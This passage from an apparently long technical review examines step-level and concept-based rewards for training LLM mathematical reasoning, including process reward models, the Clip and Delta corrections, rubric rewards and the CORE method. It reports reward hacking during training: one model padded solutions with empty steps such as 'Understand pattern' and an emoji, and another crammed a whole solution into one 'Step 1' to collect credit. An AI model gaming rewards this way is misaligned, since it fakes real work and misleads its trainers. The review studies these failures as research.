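A common way to label a step is to have a language model finish the solution from there. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Jiaxuan Gao, Shusheng Xu and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) labels each step with the fraction of continuations that succeed, so a step with six successes out of eight gets 0.75. *AutoPSV* (2024) instead tracks an outcome reward model's predictions from step to step and marks an error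 where they drop sharply, which requires no continuations.

A developer can also use a language model to judge each step, as in the count above. This is at least an attempt to assess validity, though Taşaltı and colleagues found that such judges can miss a wrong number in the middle of a solution.

### Promising steps and valid steps

Sampled continuations measure whether a step is likely to lead to the right answer, not whether it is valid. Solution B to the fraction problem strikes out the exponents, which leaves (37 + 13)/(37 + 24). Only two additions remain, so nearly every continuation will reach 50/61 and the invalid step will get a label close to 1. Factoring the numerator, as in Solution A, is valid but leaves more arithmetic to do. If two of eight continuations from that step get the wrong answer, its label is 0.75.

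Counting a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer makes more errors of this kind. If a model recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time, the rule will count that step as correct 94% of the time. If a valid step on a hard problem leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, the rule will count it as wrong 66% of the time. The label also doesn't depend on which concept the step uses. Multiplying everything out, as in Solution C, scores as well as using the identity if its continuations are equally accurate.

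Even exact chances of success can be a bad reward. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy trained to maximise their sum can be far from the best one, losing at least a third of the maximum reward in the case they construct. Rewarding the *change* in the chance of success at each step is safe, because the changes add up to the final result minus the chance at the start. Suppose a model solves the fraction problem half the time (the numbers are invented):

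| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, with its last line repeated five times | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.5 |

If each step's reward is the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point, summing the rewards favors longer solutions. Rewarding the change in that chance avoids this problem, but the valid and invalid derivations still get the same total, just as they would if only the answer were rewarded. The changes can show which step settled the answer, which may speed up learning, but they don't show whether that step was valid. In Solution B, all the credit goes to the invalid step of striking out the exponents.

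Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, divide a solution's advantage among its tokens according to how much each one influences the final answer. They report better results than with ordinary GRPO, but their method has a similar limitation. The tokens that strike out the exponents probably influence Solution B's answer the most, so they would get the largest share of the advantage.

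### Padding a solution with easy steps

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct using PPO and a process reward model. The model received the sum of its step scores, plus 5 if the final answer was right. If every step scored 0.9, a solution with three useful steps and the right answer would receive 7.7, while one with twenty remarks such as "Look at the numbers" and a wrong answer would receive 18.

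The model learned to do roughly this. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps like "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93) without doing any mathematics, followed by single words and an emoji. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13, and the total reward was 146.42. The model was rewarded for things that belong in a good solution without producing one, as also happened when Alam and Rastogi rewarded only sorting.

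In October 2024, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − threshold, 0)

*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last step receives no step-level reward because the answer reward already covers it.

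For example, suppose a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.8, and a padded version adds ten useless steps that score 0.9 each.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus ten useless steps | 11.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

With Clip, a step can lose reward but never earn any, so padding can't increase the total. A useless step that scores 0.2 loses 0.6. With Delta, the later scores cancel, so the rewards from any step onwards, including the first, add up to that step's own score. Adding more steps therefore can't increase its credit.

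| Training reward | MATH, % correct |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9 |
| Answer only | 30.6 |
| Answer and plain step scores | 11.2 |
| Answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3 |
| Answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7 |
| Answer and step scores with both | 31.4 |

The 11.2% was measured after the first pass through the training data, and performance got worse in later passes. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse, with accuracy falling from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

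The corrections prevented the damage, but the step scores then improved on the answer reward alone by less than a point. This may be because the step labels came from sampled continuations. Such labels estimate the chance of a right answer, and the answer reward already checks whether the answer is right.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a process reward model in its January 2025 report on R1, an influential reasoning model. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a trained scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but considered the benefit too small to justify the extra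 compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Matching the calculations in a worked solution

Comparing the model's steps with a reference solution avoids the need for a trained scorer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this with GSM8K, whose problems come with worked solutions. A step counted as correct if its result matched a calculation in the worked solution. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the worked solution.

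They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with this reward, an answer reward, and three mixtures of the two. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems but examined the reasoning of only some of the models, on 45 of those problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy, % | Share of solutions with valid reasoning | Average difference from reference length, in steps | Share of steps matching the reference |
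|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Answer only | 53.75 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 10% process, 90% answer | 49.30 | – | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% answer | 57.40 | – | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% answer | 61.10 | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| Process only | 63.73 | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy and the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process-only training produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference than answer-only training did, but their results show the opposite for both. The process-only model also matched fewer reference steps than the answer-only model, which is odd because its reward measured nearly the same thing.

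On 45 problems, the process-only model produced 10 valid solutions and the answer-only model produced 18, a difference that could be chance. The process-only model's drop from the untrained model's 25 is harder to attribute to chance. Palandye and colleagues report that the process-only model often contradicted itself in its long solutions, which a reward that checks each number separately does nothing to discourage.

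The ten-point gain in accuracy is large for a test of this size, but it comes from a single training run of each kind. The process reward also gave the model more information, because it drew on complete worked solutions. The last calculation in a worked solution normally produces the final answer, so even the process-only reward partly checked the answer. The gains over the untrained model are inflated because that model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

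In one example, the models differed in which concept they chose. A problem about crepe paper required the perimeter of a 20-by-15-foot rectangle, which is 70 feet. The untrained and answer-only models calculated the area, 300 square feet, while the process-only model and the one trained with 90% process reward found the perimeter. Rewarding matching calculations can therefore teach the right concept when the wrong one leads to different numbers. Like Zhang and colleagues' exact step check, it can also penalize valid solutions that use a different method.

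### Filtering rollouts by their step scores

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores only to choose which rollouts to train on, not in the reward. Its method, PROF, samples more rollouts than it needs and averages the step scores in each. It keeps the rollouts with correct answers that have the highest averages and those with wrong answers that have the lowest, in numbers as equal as possible. It then trains the model on them using GRPO with an ordinary final-answer reward.

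Suppose PROF samples eight rollouts and keeps four. Five have the right answer, with average step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three have the wrong answer, with scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. PROF keeps the two highest-scoring right answers and the two lowest-scoring wrong ones. An accurate scorer would put Solution B low among the right answers, so training wouldn't reinforce it. The wrong answer with 0.7 could be Solution D, which factors correctly and then makes an addition error. Because PROF drops it, training doesn't penalize the correct factoring.

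If only one or two of the eight rollouts have the right answer, however, PROF keeps them regardless of their step scores. Ding and colleagues found that right answers are most likely to have flawed reasoning behind them when a model rarely solves the problem, so PROF filters correct answers least on the problems where their reasoning is most often flawed.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with an answer reward and with a blend that adds the average step score to the answer reward. These are average accuracies on five benchmarks:

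| Starting model | Answer only | Blend | PROF, filtering right answers only | PROF, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

When step scores were blended with the answer reward, the Qwen models' solutions grew long and repetitive. Averaging the step scores removes the reward for adding more steps, but easy steps still raise the average if they score higher than the steps that solve the problem. PROF uses extra compute for sampling and scoring, but it still outperformed the answer reward when Ye and colleagues matched total compute.

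The evidence that PROF improves reasoning is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Before training, Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's right answers. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lower step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the step scores were only a modest guide to soundness. After training, 8% of right answers had flawed reasoning with the answer reward, and 6% did with PROF.

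The answer reward seems to have caused most of the fall from 26% to 8%, although the two figures may come from different sets of problems. That would support Wen and colleagues, but Ding and colleagues saw no such fall with the same base model and a different judge.

Ye and colleagues also sampled continuations from the steps of both trained models. Continuations from the PROF model's steps reached the right answer more often, by between 9% and 37% depending on the benchmark. This shows that the steps were promising but not that they were valid, although Ye and colleagues treat it as a measure of reasoning quality.

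### Comparing wrong answers only with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores in the reward but limit how much they can help a wrong answer. In their method, PROGRS,

advantage = answer advantage + λ × adjusted step score

where λ sets the weight of the step scores. For a right answer, the adjusted score is simply the solution's overall step score. For a wrong answer, it is that score minus the average for all wrong answers in the group. The overall score is lower when the scores of neighbouring steps vary a lot.

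In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest value of

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4. The true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81, with x and y larger than w and z. This is pattern reuse, since setting the variables equal works for many symmetric expressions, but this one isn't symmetric. The solution was fluent, and its step score was 0.736, while the average for wrong answers in the group was 0.643.

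Suppose the group had one right answer and three wrong ones, and λ was 1. Each wrong rollout would have an answer advantage of −0.58. Adding the raw step score would raise this rollout's advantage to +0.16, so training would make a wrong solution more likely. Adding the adjusted score, 0.093, would leave the advantage at −0.48.

If every rollout in the group is wrong, the answer advantages are all zero and only the adjusted step scores affect training. The model can then learn from problems where an answer reward alone provides no signal. But in such a group the solution above would have a positive advantage, so training would reinforce its false assumption.

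With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% for an answer reward. Without the adjustment for wrong answers, it scored 67.8%, so the adjustment seems essential. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did best on three of the six benchmarks, but an answer-only baseline beat it on the other three, including AMC 2023, where the baseline scored 66.0% and PROGRS scored 57.0%. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured only final answers, so these results don't show whether the reasoning became more valid.

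### Tying rubric items to steps

A step score comes without a reason, whereas a rubric item specifies what the solution should contain. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* uses rubrics that GPT-5 wrote by comparing correct and flawed solutions to each problem. In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). The recommended steps in the rubric are to multiply the two equations to get 12, expand the product into xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and conclude that the answer is 10. The rubric also lists leaving out the 2 as a mistake to avoid.

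During training, another language model decides which items apply to each solution and which step each item belongs to. The method adds up the points for each step, normalises the total against the totals for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts, and adds the result to the answer advantage for that step's tokens.

Suppose two rollouts both multiply the equations in step 1. In step 2, one expands the product correctly and the other leaves out the 2, which leads to a wrong answer of 12.

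| Rollout | Answer advantage | Total for step 1 | Total for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands correctly | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Leaves out the 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The mistake now gets a larger penalty than the step before it. But the correct first step in the wrong solution still gets −1, because both rollouts earned the same rubric points for that step and the answer advantage applies to every token. Comparing steps by number also assumes that steps with the same number serve the same purpose in every solution.

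This rubric comes closer than the other step rewards to rewarding a concept, because it gives points for a particular idea, multiplying the equations. A model that correctly solved for x and y separately would miss most of the points.

Training Qwen3-8B with an answer reward gave an average accuracy of 67.3% on six benchmarks. A single rubric score for the whole solution gave 69.0%, and tying the rubric items to individual steps gave 72.5%. The two rubric methods used the same rubrics and the same judge, so comparing them is a fair test of step-level credit. The judge agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether an item applied and 81% of the time on which step it belonged to.

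Other evidence in the paper is less convincing. With the whole-solution rubric, 10 of 29 AIME 2025 attempts (34.5%) had a right answer and only correct steps, compared with 14 of 30 (46.7%) with step-wise rubrics. That difference could easily be chance. Repetitive loops fell from 48.1% of responses to 26.5%, in a much larger sample. The paper attributes the loops to models rechecking their work to score higher on the whole-solution rubric. However, the model looped in 56.8% of its responses before any training, so that can't be the only cause.

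Without normalisation across rollouts, the model put its entire solution into a single "Step 1", which collected all the rubric credit, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%. This is the opposite of padding, but in both cases the model gained reward because it could decide what counted as a step, which DeepSeek had warned was hard to define.

### How much data outcomes require

If learning from outcomes took vastly more data than learning from steps, step labels could be worth their cost despite these problems. Jia and colleagues' main theorem rules out an exponential penalty in their setting. In their bound, the number of solutions that is enough to learn from outcomes grows in proportion to

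H³ × C

where H is the number of steps and C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the bound by eight.

More exactly, C is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action there more often than the policy that produced the data. C can stay small when many routes pass through the same situations. Suppose a robot makes 20 moves, each time choosing at random between two squares. Any complete route has a chance of about one in a million, but the robot makes each choice from each square a quarter of the time, so C is at most 4.

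A language model's situation is the entire text so far, so by the last step it includes the whole solution, and C can be as large as it would be for complete routes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this. Their comparison still holds, but if C is that large, learning from either kind of data could require an impractical number of solutions.

The theorem also covers only a fixed set of solutions, whereas a model in reinforcement learning generates new ones during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies that case and proves that the gap between outcome and step feedback can be exponential. It also gives a simpler, more efficient method for settings where each action has only one possible result, as when a language model adds a token to its text.

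The assumption that matters most for concepts is that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. Solution B's two steps deserve rewards of 0 and 1, so in this theory its outcome would reflect the bad step, but a final-answer check gives it full marks.

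## Concept-Oriented Reinforcement and its textbook quizzes

Gao and colleagues try to change what a model writes during training, whereas step rewards score what it has already written. Their method, Concept-Oriented Reinforcement (CORE), trains the model on multiple-choice questions about particular concepts. When the model fails a question, the trainer can put the relevant definition or theorem into the prompt. They do this because an answer reward is too coarse to specify a concept.

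The material comes from *Advanced Algebra*, a Chinese university textbook whose exercises the researchers considered unlikely to be in the models' training data. They scanned the book, translated it into English with GPT-4o and checked the important parts by hand. This gave them 236 concepts, each a short text such as the definition of an orthogonal matrix, and 140 multiple-choice exercises, which they kept for testing. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote new quizzes from the concepts, and GPT-4o filtered them, leaving 1,110 for training, each linked to its concept.

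### Reciting a definition and applying it

Gao and colleagues want to close what they call the *definition–application gap*, in which a model can state a definition or theorem correctly but fails to apply it. In one of their examples, a model correctly stated the rational root theorem: if a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term. It then had to judge the claim that if q/p is a root, q divides the constant term. The model rejected the claim because p and q were "reversed", but the claim is true because q is now the numerator.

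The gap also exists outside mathematics. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they gave wrong answers to about 27% of yes-or-no questions about examples of it, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

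Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a good definition is strong evidence of understanding in a person because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Models can misunderstand them in other ways, so a good definition is weaker evidence that a model understands the concept.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap in mathematics by asking a model each question four times, with the four options in a different order each time. Their "robust" scoring gives credit only if the model answers correctly in all four orders. The last column of the table shows the robust score expected if the four attempts were independent and every question were equally hard.

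| Model | Single attempt, % right | All four orders, % right | Four independent attempts, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3 | 45.9 | 31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8 | 36.3 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 20.3 | 4 |

Gao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on shallow heuristics. But a model is less likely to answer correctly four times in a row than once, even if the order of the options has no effect. Questions also differ in difficulty, which raises the expected score for four in a row above the figures in the last column. If a model unaffected by the order always got 40% of the questions right and had a 57% chance on each attempt at the others, it would score 74% on single attempts and 46% on four in a row, almost exactly Qwen's results.

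Strict scoring has a similar effect in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a study of visual puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B answered 63% of the test questions correctly. It correctly answered at least one of ten questions about the same rule for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

A simple control would be to ask each question four times without shuffling the options. Majority voting results are more informative than single attempts because voting averages out some of the randomness. With voting, Qwen's drop shrinks from 28 points to 11, while OLMo still loses 26 and Llama 24. The order of the options therefore probably affects OLMo and Llama. But a model that knows the concept could still lose points this way if it tends to favour option A when unsure.

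The measurements also don't show that answer-only training causes the gap, because they don't compare a model before and after such training. Qwen2-Math-7B is a base model. Its developers applied reinforcement learning only to a separate "Instruct" version, so any gap it has must come from earlier training.

The results of Mancoridis and colleagues allow a rough comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same base model but had much more training with answer rewards. R1 did somewhat better than V3 at classifying examples, about the same at producing them, and worse at editing them, failing 52% of the time compared with V3's 36%. These results don't clearly show that answer rewards widen or narrow the gap.

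Newer models still make this kind of mistake on much harder material. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a proof that applied a real theorem outside its conditions. The theorem covers a simpler case, and the point of the question was that this case didn't apply. The paper's automatic check missed four flawed proofs. Comparing each named theorem's conditions with the problem would have caught three of them.

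### Three ways to train on a concept

*CORE-Base* is ordinary GRPO on the quizzes, with an answer-only reward and four solutions per quiz. Concepts enter only through the choice of questions.

*CORE-CR* (for "concept-guided trajectory replacement") starts in the same way but steps in when all four solutions are wrong:

1. The trainer puts the text of the quiz's concept in front of the question.
2. The model writes between one and three new solutions with this prompt.
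3. The new solutions replace randomly chosen ones from the failed group.
4. Each new solution earns the usual 1 or 0 plus a bonus of 0.4.
5. GRPO updates the model on the mixed group.

Without the replacement, the model would learn nothing from the quiz. The bonus has an odd effect, however, because as Gao and colleagues write the formula, a new solution gets it whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the trainer replaces two of the four solutions:

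| New solutions | Rewards | Advantages of the new solutions | Advantage of each old solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.4, 1.4, 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −1 |
| One right | 1.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | +1.66, −0.09 | −0.79 |
| Both wrong | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −1 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so two wrong solutions written with the concept in the prompt get the same advantages as two right ones. When both are right, the bonus has no effect, since rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. The formula does not measure whether a solution used the concept.

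The model may also do less well once the text is removed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model is less likely to produce solutions with phrases like "Given the hint" when the prompt contains no hint, so what it learns from them transfers less well.

*CORE-KL* tackles this directly by training the model to behave without the concept text as it does with it. When all four solutions are wrong, the model writes a reference solution with the concept in its prompt. At each token of that solution, the trainer compares two sets of probabilities for the next token: P, with the concept in the prompt, and Q, without it. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

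D(P‖Q) = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The training loss, which the update tries to reduce, becomes

total loss = GRPO loss + λ × sum of D(P‖Q) over the reference solution

For example, suppose the model continues a sentence with "not" 80% of the time and "also" 20% of the time when the definition is in its prompt, but 30% and 70% of the time when it isn't. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If training raises the probability of "not" without the definition from 30% to 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.03.

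The weight λ is 0.03 if the reference solution has the right answer and 0.005 if it doesn't, so a wrong reference still influences the model, but with a sixth of the weight.

CORE-Base changes the problems, and CORE-CR also changes some of the prompts, but both still base a solution's reward only on whether its answer is right. The KL term departs further from answer-only reward because it gives the model a target for every token. The answer affects only how strongly the trainer enforces that target.

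CORE-CR and CORE-KL are also triggered on only a minority of quizzes. Before training, Qwen2-Math-7B was right in 74% of single attempts on the diagnostic quizzes, so all four attempts could fail on at most 26% of them, and probably on far fewer. The four-option format makes the trigger even less sensitive, because a model that guesses at random will get at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time. When that happens, the concept text never appears, and GRPO reinforces the lucky guess.

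### The textbook exercises

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B with each variant and tested it on the 140 textbook exercises and ten other benchmarks, without any concept text in the prompts. They took the majority answer from 21 samples. They also tested a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Textbook exercises solved | Textbook, % | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
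| None | 65 | 46.4 | 64.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63 | 45.0 | 62.2 |
| CORE-Base | 71 | 50.7 | 66.7 |
| CORE-CR | 73 | 52.1 | 67.2 |
| CORE-KL | 78 | 55.7 | 67.0 |

Each exercise is worth 0.7 points. CORE-CR beat CORE-Base by two exercises, which is far too few to show that replacing solutions helped. CORE-KL's lead of seven is more promising but still uncertain, because the models differ a lot in which exercises they solve. The untrained model solved 65 exercises, but only 48 of those were also solved by all three trained models (Base, CR and KL).

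On the other ten benchmarks, most of the gain came from training on quizzes with an answer-only reward (CORE-Base), which raised the average by 2.2 points. Adding concept text raised it by a further 0.5 points with CORE-CR and 0.3 with CORE-KL.

Gao and colleagues report in their conference abstract that the largest improvements are on concept-heavy material. The best support comes from TheoremQA, where a model must apply a theorem to a problem. CORE-KL raised the score on that test from 34.6% to 44.2%, but all the reported TheoremQA scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the test had only 52 questions and that the gain was five questions. Supervised fine-tuning also reached 44.2%, and it had the highest F1 score on CounterMath, which asks for counterexamples to mathematical statements (16.7, against 15.8 for CORE-KL). Supervised fine-tuning did serious damage elsewhere, lowering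 the MATH score by almost 10 points, so CORE is clearly the better method overall, but its advantage does not appear on the two outside tests that come closest to measuring concepts.

The method did much less for other models. Gao and colleagues applied CORE-CR to three of them and report averages over nine benchmarks:

| Model | Before | After CORE-CR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.7 | 73.1 |
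| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 58.9 |

Gao and colleagues call these improvements consistent, but scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 3.3 points on one benchmark and lost 2.9 on another. These results don't include the textbook exercises or a comparison with CORE-Base, so they don't show whether these models got better at applying concepts.

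CORE-CR also improved Qwen2-Math-7B when it used PPO instead of GRPO, but the gain on OlympiadBench was 0.6 points, compared with 5.8 with GRPO.

### Reading nineteen solutions

Gao and colleagues also read some solutions to see whether the models had used the right concepts. They chose the 19 textbook exercises that both CORE-CR and CORE-KL solved but that either the untrained model or CORE-Base (or both) got wrong. In 10, both solutions named the target concept, used it correctly and showed no sign of guessing or surface matching. The other 9 were mixed, and no exercise had two solutions that relied on heuristics alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that CORE works mainly by improving how a model selects and applies concepts.

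That conclusion requires a comparison with CORE-Base, but they read only successful solutions by the two models trained with concept text. If CORE-Base's successful solutions also used the target concept about half the time, the concept text didn't change how often successful solutions used the concept. CORE-Base had solved 12 of the 19 exercises, leaving 7 where concept text might have helped. The "heuristic" label applied only when both solutions relied on heuristics and neither used the concept, so a count of zero isn't very surprising.

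The paper's worked example is revealing, but it also weakens the paper's case. The model is given orthogonal matrices A and B, a nonzero number k and an invertible matrix P, and has to choose which of A + B, kA, AB and P⁻¹AP is also orthogonal.

A matrix M is orthogonal if MᵀM = I, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. If A and B are orthogonal, then (AB)ᵀ(AB) = BᵀAᵀAB = BᵀB = I, so AB is orthogonal. For kA, (kA)ᵀ(kA) = k²I, which equals I only if k is 1 or −1.

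CORE-Base classified both kA and AB as orthogonal and chose kA. It made the same mistake when its prompt included the definition. CORE-KL, without the definition, correctly classified kA as orthogonal only when k is ±1 and chose AB.

CORE-KL's solution rules out kA for a good reason, but its reason for choosing AB is wrong. Its argument is that the columns of AB are linear combinations of the columns of A, which are perpendicular and of length 1, so the columns of AB must also be perpendicular and of length 1. This doesn't follow, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2. The argument needs the fact that B is orthogonal, which the solution never uses. So the solution chosen to illustrate genuine concept use is at least partly a false positive.

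Gao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant concepts would distract the models. They put one, two or three concepts from other chapters in front of each exercise, then counted how many of its previously solved exercises each model still got right. CORE-CR lost the least accuracy, followed by CORE-KL, while the untrained model and CORE-Base lost more.

This is some evidence that the models learned to judge whether a concept applies. But CORE-CR and CORE-KL were trained on questions with concept text in front, and the other two models were not, so CORE-CR and CORE-KL may have been more used to the layout. Each exercise had only one set of distractors at each level, and the comparison on exercises that all four models had solved used 48 questions, each worth about 2 points.

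### What the controls rule out

Random rewards had improved some other Qwen models, so Gao and colleagues tested them on Qwen2-Math-7B. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose only from 78.3 to 78.4, while CORE-Base reached 80.2 and CORE-CR reached 80.5. The gains on these benchmarks therefore depended on rewarding the right answers. The comparison does not include the textbook exercises.

In another control, the model wrote six solutions to each question and trained on the four with the highest rewards. Its average stayed at 78.3. Gao and colleagues conclude from the two controls that GRPO alone doesn't produce the gains, but CORE-Base also uses only GRPO, applied to the quizzes.

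Keeping the best four of six answers also removes most of what GRPO learns from. If a model answers a question correctly 75% of the time, all four answers in an ordinary group are correct in 32% of cases, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The best four of six are all correct in 83% of cases. This control probably failed because it discarded the wrong answers that GRPO needs to compare with correct ones.

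A third experiment tested whether the gains came from the larger models that prepared the quizzes. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 885 quizzes instead, and the researchers kept the 670 that it could answer consistently. CORE-CR with these quizzes raised the average score across eight benchmarks by about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the original quizzes. So most of the improvement on those benchmarks is possible without a much stronger teacher.

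The CORE experiments lack a control with the same amount of answer-only training on ordinary problems. Gao and colleagues claim gains over "reinforcement-only training" in their conference abstract, but CORE-Base, the natural candidate for that comparison, already uses the concept quizzes. Without a run on, say, 1,110 ordinary algebra questions, nobody can tell how much of CORE-Base's gain comes from the link to concepts and how much from practice of any kind. Wang and colleagues' experiments with a single training problem show how large the gain from practice alone can be. The quizzes are also multiple-choice, like the textbook exercises, so training on them could raise scores on that test in particular.

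A closely related method does have this control. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 8,300 mathematics and science problems, using either plain GRPO or GRPO with hints added when every solution in a group was wrong. To write a hint, the model was given the correct answer, explained it, and reduced the explanation to the core knowledge needed. One solution in each retried group was generated without a hint, and there was no bonus for using a hint.

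| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | GRPO with its own hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.6 | 35.9 | 37.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.5 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 |

These are averages over six benchmarks, with no hints in the test prompts. Hints added 0.8 to 1.8 points on top of the 9 to 22 gained with plain GRPO. Hints written by a stronger model, o4-mini, added up to 3.4. Chen and colleagues also found that abstract hints worked better than ones that gave away more of the solution, and that revealing the answer hurt performance. They report that hints also raised pass@1024, which stayed at the base model's level with plain GRPO. If that result holds up, concept prompts can help a model solve problems it can't learn to solve from an answer reward alone, even though the average gain is small.

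How much a prompt helps depends on which concepts it contains. In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a correct solution to each of 1,374 competition problems and had it extract the "knowledge points" needed to solve the problem. Giving a 1.5-billion-parameter model all of these points, about six per problem, raised its average score only from 60.5% to 61.0%. Giving it two or three at random worked about as well, at 61.2%. When a similar number were chosen for each problem by testing combinations, the score reached 63.9%, though some of that advantage comes from picking the combinations that happened to score best on the same problems.

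After reinforcement learning with selected knowledge points, the model averaged 70.1% when tested without them and 74.2% when tested with them. Training had improved its unaided performance, but it still did better when given the relevant concepts, so it hadn't fully learned to select them itself.

These results suggest another control for CORE, since any extra text might help by making a model vary its approach. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which uses concept hints to search for solutions, has a baseline that replaces the problem's concept with one of ten general-purpose hints. Training CORE-CR with such hints, or with concepts from the wrong chapter, would show whether the concept itself matters.

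### Rewarding the use of a concept

The most direct way to fix a reward that ignores concepts is to reward their use, and Gao and colleagues tried this as a comparison. They added a concept verifier to CORE-Base, using another copy of Qwen2-Math-7B to check whether each solution explicitly and correctly used the target concept. If it did, the solution earned an extra 0.4 as a process reward, whether or not its answer was right.

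If the fraction problem had been a quiz on the sum-of-cubes identity, an accurate verifier would produce these rewards:

| Solution | Answer | Concept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sum-of-cubes identity | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B: strikes out exponents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: multiplies everything out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: identity, then 37 + 13 = 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An answer reward gives A and B the same score. The verifier would score them differently, but it would still treat C, which is valid, the same as B, which isn't.

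In practice it did worse than concept prompting:

| Benchmark | Untrained | CORE-Base | CORE-Base with verifier | CORE-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| ASDiv | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| MAWPS | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| TabMWP | 90.2 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
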